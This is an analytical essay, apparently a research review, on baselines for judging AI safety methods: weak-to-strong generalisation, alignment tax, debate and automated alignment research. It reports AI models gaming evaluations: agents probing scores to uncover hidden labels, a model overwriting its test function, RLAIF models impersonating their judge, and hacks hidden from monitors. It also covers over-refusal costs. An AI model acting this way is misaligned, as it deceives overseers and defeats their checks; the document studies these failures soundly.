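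Here "untrained" means before the new safety training, and 1 is the best possible score on the safety test. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. This maximum differs from PGR's ceiling. Even perfect supervision might not get a small model to 1, so the remaining gap includes the model's limits as well as the method's faults.

Each alignment failure had three to five safety tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each test. This favours methods that improve results on every test. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43.

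By this measure, the best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking, 82 per cent for deception, 39 per cent for concealing uncertainty and 26 per cent for sycophancy. These figures are probably a little high because, as Chen and colleagues note, each is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have benefited from noise. However, the top method for each failure also beat the original model on a safety test that the agents never saw.

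The researchers used a different baseline for capability, the same model before safety training. They compared each trained model with it on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). They rejected a method if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

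The study therefore uses an idealised baseline for safety and an achievable one for capability, which makes sense if the aim is to eliminate a failure without making the model less useful. But the two results are easy to misread side by side. Closing 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy can sound poor, even though the model is less sycophantic than the one the developer started with, and a method can pass the capability check even if the model gets worse.

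IFEval scores fell for all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K. Each capability test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the tests would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests rule out a collapse in capability but don't establish that capability is unchanged.

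Another part of the study shows how an achievable baseline can change the verdict on safety. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising safety training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. With the agent's best training, the model scored 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten failures. That was 35 points below a perfect score but only 7 below the released model's 72 per cent. A developer who wanted to replace some of its usual training would care more about the gap with the released model.

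### What a ceiling can isolate

A ceiling is most useful for finding the cause of a loss in performance. If two models differ only in the labels they trained on, a bigger network or better prompting cannot explain the gap between them. The experimenter still has to choose the right ceiling.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) gives a good example with reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. The researchers trained students on weak labels from one set of preferences and tested them on another. With the paper's own method, called ANCHOR, students scored on average 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels from the second set. It would be natural to blame the weak labels. But a model trained on correct labels from the *first* set also fell short, by 5.22 points. The gap therefore has two parts:

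**5.45 = 5.22 (change of preferences) + 0.23 (weak labels)**

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels had a total gap of 6.37 points, of which 1.15 came from the labels. Its total gap is only 17 per cent larger than ANCHOR's, but its loss from the labels is five times as large. The second comparison is fairer if the aim is to find out which method handles bad labels better.

A ceiling is also more stable than a comparison with rival systems. The ceiling for a given model, dataset and training procedure stays the same when another company releases a better model, so researchers can repeat the experiment years later and see whether supervision has improved.

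It does change if they use a different model, so comparing PGRs across models can be misleading. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that got 56.6 per cent of test images right. It supervised two students built on different pretrained vision models:

| Student's vision model | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
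| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The second student is more accurate, but it has a lower PGR because its vision model could have done much better with perfect supervision. It is the better choice for someone who wants a good classifier, and its low PGR makes it the one to examine for someone who wants to know where supervision wastes the most potential. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reported test accuracy instead of relying on PGR because it found that differences in PGR between weak supervisors revealed little.

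### Tasks nobody can grade

Training a ceiling model requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have these when superhuman models do work that people cannot evaluate. Safe training matters most for that work. The closed fraction has the same limitation, because someone must be able to score the safety test. Chen and colleagues' study also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which limits the claim to failures researchers already know how to measure.

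Defenders of this baseline reply that tasks with known answers can stand in for tasks whose answers are unknown, as long as the experimenter hides the answers from the supervisor and the student. If a method closes most of the gap to perfect supervision under those conditions, it may also work when nobody knows the answers.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this in 2021, now known as sandwiching. The model is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, and the experts judge how well they did. Burns and colleagues describe their experiment as similar, with weak and strong models in place of weak and strong humans. Debate experiments, in which AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge, often hide information from the judge that the experimenter can check.

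The same approach could work for research tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests asking non-experts, with help from AI agents, to solve research problems from completed projects whose results are too recent to be in the agents' training data. The experimenter could then check the non-experts' conclusions against the known results. Older models would allow more of these tests because more research has been completed since their training data ended.

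Hidden answers are an imperfect substitute, however, because the task may be unusually easy for the student. Burns and colleagues think their language models had probably seen similar questions during pretraining, whereas a superhuman model might have skills that no human text demonstrates. Their image experiment avoided part of this problem by using vision models that had not been trained on image labels, and the students still recovered about half of the gap.

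A weak model's mistakes may also differ from people's. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including when people are wrong, so human mistakes could be easier for them to copy. In the 2023 experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap partly because they copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but this pattern may not hold with human supervisors.

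Hidden answers can also leak. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions without limit and gave them the PGR each time. Some agents changed the prediction for one question and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could score well without learning anything from the supervisor. On a task with no answer key, the first trick would be impossible because there would be no PGR to check, and the second might fail without anyone noticing.

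Even honest researchers can tune a method too closely to the correct labels. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against these labels many times while developing their methods. As a precaution, they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end.

Most of these differences make the substitute easier than the real task, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. If a method recovers only a tenth of the gap when humans can work out the answers, we have little reason to expect it to do better when they can't. But a method that recovers nearly all of the gap might still fail on the harder task.

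### When the ceiling is too low

Correct labels do not guarantee that a model does as well as it can. On some of their language datasets, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 82 per cent when they used correct labels to fine-tune the whole model, but only 72 per cent when they used them to train a simple classifier on the unchanged model's internal activations. Either score could be treated as the result of perfect supervision, although they are 10 points apart.

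A ceiling that is too low makes the safe method look better than it is. This can happen during a study if the researchers improve the student's training but not the ceiling model's. Burns and colleagues avoided this on the preference task. Extra training on the text of the answers helped their students, but it also helped models trained on correct labels, so they gave the ceiling models the same extra training. The performance gap recovered (PGR) still rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

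Suppose extra training raises the earlier student from 84 to 87. Against the old ceiling of 90, PGR rises from 0.8 to 0.9. But if the same training would raise the ceiling to 93, the correct PGR is 27/33, or about 0.82. Most of the apparent progress came from training that would have helped any version of the model.

In some experiments, another model scores higher than the supposed ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) gives no PGR for one pair of models on two of its four tests, because the weak supervisor scored higher than the ceiling, which makes the measure invalid. ANCHOR's students also beat their ceiling by an average of 0.11 points when the training and test preferences came from the same set.

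A difference that small could be noise, but a student can also really beat its ceiling. Burns and colleagues wanted the ceiling to represent everything the strong model knows, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that students also gain knowledge from their supervisors. A small model may be right about some questions that a larger one gets wrong, and its labels can pass that knowledge on. The ceiling is therefore an estimate of what the strong model could do with correct labels, not a strict limit on what it can learn.

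### Falling short of something nobody can build

Developers cannot choose to train under perfect supervision, so if a safe method scores 84 and perfect supervision would give 90, the 6-point gap is no reason to reject the method unless some real alternative does better. The comparison is more useful for deciding what to improve. If correct labels would add 16 points, it may be worth paying experts to check more of the training data, but if they would add only one, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

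PGR can even be high when the method is a bad choice. A developer often has a few correct labels, and could fine-tune the strong model directly on those instead of using a weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical study, therefore reports a second measure alongside PGR, called the outperforming ratio (OPR):

**OPR = error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / error of the student**

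Each error is the excess over the lowest error any model could achieve. If OPR is less than 1, training on the few correct labels gives a better model and uses less compute.

In the earlier example, the student scores 84. If a perfect score is possible, its error is 16 points. Suppose the strong model scores 88 after training on the few correct labels, for an error of 12 points. OPR is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the developer should use the correct labels directly. PGR is still 0.8, because its formula doesn't include the score from training on those labels.

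Similarly, in the chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. The model had already seen many chess games in pretraining.

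## The case for comparing with the strongest alternative a developer could build

A developer can only choose among the systems it could train with the staff, data and computers it has. The best of these is a natural baseline for a safe method, because it is what the developer gives up by using the safe method.

Let A₁ to Aₙ be the held-out scores of the other systems the developer could build on the same budget. Then

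**lead = safe method's score − max(A₁, …, Aₙ)**

The lead is the alignment tax with its sign reversed. If the alternatives score 70, 76 and 83, a safe method that scores 80 is 3 points behind the strongest, so its lead is −3. The method beats the average of the alternatives, but a developer who cared only about capability would still build the system that scores 83.

The alternatives must use the same real supervision as the safe method. If contractors spend ten minutes judging each of the safe system's answers, the alternatives should get the same contractors for ten minutes per answer, not an answer key. The alternatives should also include the fixes a competent team would make. Otherwise the comparison may mostly measure a flaw that no serious developer would leave in place.

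*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* points out that developers already have commercial incentives to solve some reward hacking problems. Customers will complain about a coding assistant that fakes its tests, so its developer will try to fix the problem even if it has no concern about catastrophic risk. A safe method therefore makes little difference if it prevents only the failures developers would have fixed anyway.

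### Ordinary training with repairs

For reinforcement learning, the strongest alternative will often start from outcome rewards, which score only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. A competent team would then work roughly as follows:

1. Train the model on the outcome reward.
2. Look for reward hacking, by reading samples or by using a monitor, which is another model that checks the first one's work.
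3. Patch each failure they notice, by closing the loophole, changing the reward or removing bad examples from the training data.
4. Train again, and repeat until the time or money runs out.

The post *Steering RL Training* shows why the patches matter. Qwen3-4B, a small model, earned rewards for solving programming problems but could also overwrite the function that tested its solutions. It learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and hacked 79 per cent of the time in the evaluation environment. Almost any safe method would look good next to this model, but any developer who read a few of its programs would notice the problem.

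The post therefore tests several repairs. One subtracts a penalty from the reward when a monitor flags a hack, and another screens out flagged samples. A repair succeeds only if the model hacks no more often than the study's RL baseline and performs no worse. The second condition excludes repairs that stop hacking by making the model useless.

The effect of a penalty on hacking depends on how often the monitor catches hacks. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a success earns 1, so honest attempts earn 0.4 on average. A hack always earns 1 before any penalty. If the monitor catches a fraction *d* of hacks and subtracts a penalty *p* for each, hacking earns 1 − *dp* on average. With *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 1, hacking earns 0.1, less than honest attempts. But if the model learns to hide its hacks and *d* falls to 0.3, hacking earns 0.7, more than honest attempts.

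Evasion of this kind is the main worry about using monitors in training, according to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which studies hacking in medical chat, biography writing and code. But in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o was effective at spotting hacks by a stronger model, o3-mini, when it read that model's written reasoning. They also found that adding such a monitor to the reward could make agents both more capable and better aligned, as long as the training did not optimise too hard against it.

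Some patches reduce performance more than others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared penalties with three other fixes, including inoculation prompting and data filtering. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and drops that instruction afterwards, so that the model hacks only when told to. Data filtering removes every example of hacking from the fine-tuning data before RL begins. All the fixes reduced hacking to below 20 per cent, but only penalties and filtering preserved performance on the real task. A researcher who patched the alternative with inoculation prompting alone would therefore underestimate what a developer could build.

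Every fix in *Countdown-Code* relied on some access to the true reward, or on knowing which samples were hacks. The safe method and the patched alternative should both get that information only if the developer has it. Without it, the patched alternative will be weaker than the experiment suggests.

Patching also works only on failures that someone notices. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The programs would pass their tests, and when they failed months later, the developer would blame bad luck and fix each bug separately. A method such as MONA, which removes the incentive for long-term plans, might prevent some failures that patching would miss. To find out, the developer would have to compare how often code from the patched agent and the MONA-trained agent caused later bugs, because an agent that skipped the checks would score higher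 on the original tests.

### Chat models and what they would have been without safety training

InstructGPT shows how a weak baseline can make a safe method look better than it is. People preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was given a few worked examples of the task in its prompt. On this evidence, alignment seems to have improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size would have.

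GPT-3 was a pretrained model that continued whatever text it received. As Leike says in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, such models are hard to use because they aren't trying to help. A developer who didn't care about safety would not have sold GPT-3 in that form for long. It would have fine-tuned the model to be helpful without training it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call the result a helpful-only model, and it is a much stronger alternative than the pretrained model.

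The comparison with GPT-3 combines two changes:

**safe − pretrained = (helpful-only − pretrained) + (safe − helpful-only)**

Suppose that, on some measure of usefulness, the pretrained model scores 20, the helpful-only model 70 and the safe model 65. The safe model is 45 points ahead of the pretrained one, but safety training has left it 5 points behind the helpful-only one. The InstructGPT result is evidence about the 45-point gain, but it can't show whether the safe model is more or less useful than the helpful-only one.

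Following instructions is arguably part of alignment, so it is reasonable to credit InstructGPT with the whole improvement if the aim is to show that alignment research can produce a better product. That doesn't help a developer who already intends to train for helpfulness and wants to know how much less competitive refusals and other restrictions will make the model. Leike acknowledges that the preference result leaves out content restrictions, which could add to the alignment tax if the model refuses legitimate requests.

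Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that made some legitimate uses harder. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. He notes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. But customers were comparing DALL·E 2 with its rivals, not with an untuned model. He thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market like this.

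The safe method should also be competently improved before the comparison. OpenAI removed most, though not all, of InstructGPT's losses on benchmarks by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning. Using an early version without this fix would overstate how much performance safety has to sacrifice. One could also let the weaker model use more compute when it answers. If it matches the stronger model by generating two answers and keeping the better one, Leike would call that a 100 per cent tax. The pretrained model could use the same extra compute, but he suspects that most customers would still prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size.

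Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only version of a commercial model. Yoon and colleagues approximated one by removing the internal direction associated with refusal from finished models, but safety training may have changed those models in ways that removing one direction does not undo.

### Which reference model for a reasoning model?

Reasoning models have an extra stage of training, which adds another candidate for the baseline. The *Safety Tax* results described earlier used s1.1-32B, a model built from Qwen-32B-instruct. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built from Qwen-32B-instruct. They fine-tuned each on either SafeChain, which includes long reasoning, or a dataset of flat refusals. The table gives the resulting tax in percentage points on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions.

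| Reasoning model | Safety data | Tax relative to the reasoning model | Tax relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.07 | −11.12 |
| s1.1-32B | Flat refusals | 23.24 | 5.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 1.01 | −14.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Flat refusals | 15.16 | 0 |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 8.08 | −1.01 |
| LIMO-32B | Flat refusals | 14.64 | 5.55 |

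Every tax is positive relative to the reasoning model, but SafeChain's tax is negative relative to the original model in all three cases. With flat refusals, the DeepSeek model scored the same as the original. It had lost all the benefit of reasoning training on this test, and a developer who compared it only with the original would not see that loss.

The reasoning model is the strongest alternative only if the developer is willing to release it. Before safety training, that model, s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of the harmful questions. Suppose a developer will accept at most 20 per cent. This rules out the reasoning model and its SafeChain version, which gave harmful answers to 30.8 per cent. The original model and the flat-refusal model remain, with average accuracies of 40.76 and 32.49 per cent on the three reasoning tests. The developer should release the original,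 so the relevant tax on the flat-refusal model is 8.27 points, not the 30.91 points it lost relative to the reasoning model. If the limit were 35 per cent, the SafeChain model would be the best choice, with an average accuracy of 56.31 per cent.

SafeChain reduced LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8.08 points, while the model's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The DeepSeek model lost only 1.01 points. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because SafeChain's examples came from a related model and so resembled the DeepSeek model's own reasoning. But its rate of harmful answers fell by less than that of s1.1-32B.

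Another reason not to generalize these results to all reasoning models is that the safety training used only 1,000 examples and no RL. DeepSeek's account of R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a second stage of RL intended to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning. A developer with that option would not have to rely on 1,000 examples. *Safety Tax* shows that limited safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the best available safety training would do the same.

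Later researchers have tried to reduce the safety tax. *SAVeR²* keeps the reasoning model as its reference but changes the safety training. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses RL with rewards a program can check. Another approach, described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded from earlier studies that such fixes reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

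Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of how much of the loss is avoidable. Young assumes that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in its internal activations. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capability directions. If training can shift the activations by at most B, the largest safety gain with no loss of capability is

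**B√(1 − τ)**

If τ is 0.36, for example, a perfect method could achieve a safety gain of 0.8B without reducing capability. A crude method might reduce capability anyway, and the measured tax would then reflect the method more than any real conflict between safety and capability. The reference model also matters, because Young computes the capability directions from the model before alignment, and a different starting model could have a different τ. The theory depends on the assumption about directions, and Young does not claim earlier experiments as evidence for it.

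### Debate and the weak adviser

Debate researchers have had a similar argument about what to compare their method with. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that two AI systems arguing for opposing answers would expose each other's false claims, so that a judge could supervise systems more capable and knowledgeable than itself. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions, or with the judge answering alone.

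*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested all three by having a judge choose between two answers to each question about a science-fiction story. The AI debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations a program had verified.

| How the judge answered | Human judges | AI judges |
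|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After debate | 88% | 76% |
| With the story | About 89% or more | 92.5% |

Debate improved accuracy by 28 points compared with judges on their own. Compared with consultancy, it improved accuracy by 10 points for human judges and 22 for AI judges. The last row, which uses an earlier study's estimate for humans, is the strongest alternative if the judges can read the story, and in that case AI judges should simply read it. The experimenters hid the story to imitate a judge who lacks the debaters' knowledge, so the other rows are more relevant if no judge could take in all the evidence.

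Consultancy did badly partly because the researchers ran it twice for each question, once with the adviser arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore be right exactly half the time, which is barely worse than the AI judges' 54 per cent.

In normal use, a developer would let its adviser argue for the answer it thinks is right, as open consultancy does, rather than tell it to defend the wrong answer in half of all cases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that their adviser picked the right answer for 84 per cent of questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. A judge that always believed its adviser would score 84 per cent with this one and 50 per cent with one that had assigned sides, even though its own ability to judge was the same in both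 cases.

The same study, from Google DeepMind, used nine tasks and four AI judges of different strengths. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The verdict on debate depended on both the comparator and the type of task:

| Debate compared with | Reading tasks with a hidden article | Mathematics, logic and knowledge | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with assigned sides | Better | Better | Better |
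| The judge alone, without the article | Better, except for the weakest judge | Little or no benefit for judges of middling strength, worse for the weakest and strongest | No significant difference |
| The judge with the article | Worse | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Open consultancy | Less accurate | About equal for the strongest judge, less accurate for weaker ones | About equal |

The last row uses open debate, in which one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose it. Kenton and colleagues concluded that consultancy with assigned sides is probably a weak baseline. A clear advantage over the judge alone would have been stronger evidence for debate, but they did not find one outside the reading tasks.

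But the alternative with the most accurate judgments may not be the best one for training. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate they caught many more wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones. Suppose an adviser answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and rejects 10 per cent of the wrong ones with consultancy, compared with 88 and 45 per cent with debate. Overall accuracy is about 81 per cent with both methods, but the judge catches about 7 of the 16 wrong answers with debate and only about 2 with consultancy. If the judge's decisions become rewards, consultancy will reward many more of the model's mistakes.

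Assigned consultancy is also defensible as a baseline. Kenton and colleagues included it to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training could push an adviser in that direction by rewarding it for being convincing. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. People also often rely on a single adviser, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. Comparing with assigned consultancy is a useful stress test, but it doesn't estimate what a developer would lose by using a single adviser today.

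### Giving debate a stronger opponent

Researchers have since tried several improvements to consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews the debate literature and cites an earlier study in which the strongest baseline tested was double consultancy, which uses arguments from two separate advisers. It also cites a 2025 critique of consultancy with assigned sides.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used open consultancy as their main baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, a proposer writes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The judge sees the whole problem and must label the answer correct or incorrect. They tested five pairings of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

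The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers so that a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate beat open consultancy by about 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In one of the pairings where debate didn't help, the judge checked 67–82 per cent of the time in consultancy but only 16–31 per cent in debate. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

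A small improvement to the baseline can substantially change a comparison. For one pairing of two Qwen models, debate scored 14.0 points higher than consultancy. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, the consultancy score rose while the debate score hardly changed. The gap fell to 7.3 points, so nearly half of debate's original advantage had depended on instructions that suited consultancy badly. The remaining gap does not seem to come from debate's extra compute, since doubling consultancy's compute by adding a second adviser did not close it on the programming tasks. The researchers have not yet run this check on the puzzles.

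Elasky and colleagues also tested a single critique by keeping the critic's first objection and removing the later rounds of argument. Full debate had no measurable lead over this version, although it was well ahead of a single adviser for some pairings. A developer who only wants to label answers could therefore use one critique and skip the later rounds. Those rounds might still be useful in training, which this experiment did not test.

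All of these judges were AI models, except for the humans in the science-fiction study. Human judges may use debates differently, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference in its title. Results with AI judges could therefore underestimate how much debate would help people.

### Training with debate

The studies above used debate to judge answers from finished models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model, which is closer to the choice a developer would face. The paper compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's assessment of each answer is the reward. The trained model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised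 each solution and earned more reward when the judge rejected that solution.

The researchers chose competition-style mathematics so they could check the answers without using them in training. They also trained a model on the correct answers to get an approximate ceiling. The table compares debate's best score on new problems with three possible baselines.

| Comparator | Score | Debate, at 74.7%, is |
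|---|---|---|
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% | 8.0 points ahead |
| RLAIF at its best | 72.6% | 2.1 points ahead |
| Training on correct answers | 77.3% | 2.6 points behind |

The judge's own score is only a minimum baseline, since even plain RLAIF beats it. The task determines which of the other two is the strongest achievable alternative. A developer who wanted a better mathematics model and had the answers would train on them, as Kenton and colleagues say, and debate would then be uncompetitive. For tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents, RLAIF is the more realistic alternative.

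Debate's lead of 2.1 points probably understates its advantage on tasks without an answer key. The RLAIF model reached its best score and then got worse as it learned to fool the judge, whereas the debate model stayed close to its best. A developer with an answer key could stop RLAIF training at the right moment, but a developer without one would probably stop too early or too late. A fair comparison would therefore use the RLAIF model a developer could produce without an answer key, which may score well below 72.6 per cent.

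On the other hand, the RLAIF model had a fault that a competent team might have fixed. It learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments. Anyone who read a handful of solutions would notice and could penalise the behaviour or remove the comments before the judge saw them.

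Kenton and colleagues did try two other fixes, but neither directly targets impersonation. Showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster hacking, and making the model write numbered steps reduced its best score. Debate also needed a patch, because critics learned to win by writing at great length until the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. The strongest comparator would be plain RLAIF with its exploits patched in the same way. It might still lose, since a model that can no longer impersonate the judge may find another trick, and the 2026 results don't show how many rounds of patching it would need to match debate.

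Debate also used more compute. It needed more training steps, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The RLAIF team could put the difference toward patches or a better judge, though with a better judge the supervision would no longer be the same.

### Objections to an achievable baseline

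The strongest alternative changes as developers learn, so a method that is competitive this year may not be next year. In the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier, AI agents raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 23 to 97 per cent in five days. A new method that recovered half of the gap would have beaten the best alternative when that work began, but would have been far behind it five days later.

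Defenders of this baseline can accept that it will change over time. A developer's choice changes when a better alternative appears, so comparisons with a fixed baseline would soon be misleading. Researchers can date each comparison and publish the code for the alternative, so that others can rerun the comparison with newer methods. They should also expect the safe method to improve with practice. If developers have spent years refining ordinary RL and only a few weeks on the safe method, the first comparison may underestimate the safe method.

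Future changes won't always favour the alternative. Patching depends on people noticing failures, so it may work less well as systems start to do things that people can't follow. A comparison made today could then underestimate the value of a method designed for such systems.

A harder problem is that outsiders cannot see what leading laboratories are able to build. A university researcher may compare a safe method with the best alternative in the published literature while a company has a much better one. Let X be the outsider's best alternative, A the laboratory's, and S the safe method's score. If X is no higher than A, then

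**S − X ≥ S − A**

so the outsider will, if anything, overestimate the safe method's lead. If S is 80, X is 74 and A is 82, the outsider sees a lead of 6 points where the laboratory sees a deficit of 2. This makes outside research more convincing when a safe method loses. If it can't beat the published alternatives, it is unlikely to beat better private ones, unless the laboratory can also build a better version of the safe method.

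Laboratories can run the comparison themselves, as Google DeepMind did with debate and with Farquhar and colleagues' work on MONA. But they also decide how much effort to put into each side of the comparison, and readers usually have to trust that they tried. Readers can judge this effort more easily if the laboratory describes the patches it attempted, including those that failed.

The remaining objection is that a safe method may look good only because the alternative is so bad. Suppose RLAIF falls to 50 per cent on some task and a safe method reaches 55. The safe method is competitive in the sense that matters to a developer who must choose between them, but neither may be good enough to use. The result would not show that researchers had solved the problem, or that the safe method would keep its lead once someone fixed RLAIF.

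The developer can also choose to build neither system. A comparison between two bad systems leaves out that option unless the researcher adds it, for example by measuring how well people do the task without AI. If people outscore both systems, the strongest alternative is to leave the work to them.

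## The case for asking only whether the system is capable enough

The first person to comment on Shlegeris's *The theory-practice gap* argued that aligned AI might not have to compete with unaligned AI. It would only have to be much better than humans at alignment research, because people could then hand the rest of the problem over to it.

A developer who accepts this argument compares the safe system with a fixed standard set by the job, and can ignore a rival's higher scores in mathematics or coding. If matching human experts is enough, the standard is achievable, since those experts already exist. But if the system must solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, nobody knows what level of ability would be enough.

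### How good an alignment researcher has to be

Leike set out a plan of this kind in *Alignment MVP* (2022). An MVP, or minimal viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's is an AI system aligned enough to trust with alignment research and capable enough to speed it up. He thought it would have to be more capable than the models of the time but wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work much faster and try many ideas in parallel. He also thought it wouldn't need open internet access or have to tell its users everything it knew. The following year he helped lead an OpenAI team with a similar plan. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) says the team wanted to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

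In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that building a safe automated researcher is more promising than having humans solve everything themselves. He reasons that it is no harder than building safe superintelligence, so if humans could build safe superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher and would then have its help. The plan might even work where humans alone would fail. Even if this argument is right, a safe automated researcher could still be too hard to build.

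Safe training methods could fall well short of their rivals and still be capable enough. David Lindner, who worked on MONA at Google DeepMind, told Filan on the AXRP podcast in 2025 that his team does not claim to match the superhuman AI that outcome-based RL might produce with luck or a well-specified reward. He thinks MONA could still produce a significantly superhuman system, good enough to automate alignment research, because judging research is easier than inventing it. When he advises students, he often recognizes an excellent proposal that he would not have thought of himself. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is.

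Filan suggested testing how much better than its overseer a system can become when it is trained on the overseer's approval. A researcher could train a Go program on the judgments of another program that plays like a strong amateur, then see how much stronger the trained program becomes than the one judging it. Lindner liked the idea. A good result would be encouraging, although judging research ideas is much harder than finding out who won a game of Go.

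That difficulty affects the whole plan, because a developer has to know when the system has reached the bar. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic, points out that researchers can measure progress in several areas, for example by using PGR for weak-to-strong generalisation and AI auditors to look for misbehaviour in finished models. The automated researchers in the August 2026 study also worked on failures that have benchmarks. But Leike reports that much effort in 2025 led to little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which nobody can score reliably. He hopes to work around this by having models try many things and replicate the most interesting results.

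Carlsmith similarly distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks like ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people can check mainly by thinking about it. He would automate the empirical kind first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual kind. A commenter on Leike's post doubted that one could separate the two so neatly, since every experiment involves small judgments about what to plot or which pattern to pursue. Human science catches bad judgments partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

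Leike also mentions an informal poll that gives a rough idea of how close models were to replacing an alignment team in late 2025. Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. That is a lot to give up for a tool, but far less than the whole team.

### Why a tenfold tax might be tolerable

A fixed bar allows a safe system to be much more expensive than a market would. Suppose the alignment work for a new model would cost a fraction *c* of the model's development cost if AI researchers with no alignment tax did it. If the aligned researchers need extra compute to do equally good work, at a tax rate of *t*, the cost becomes

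**c(1 + t)**

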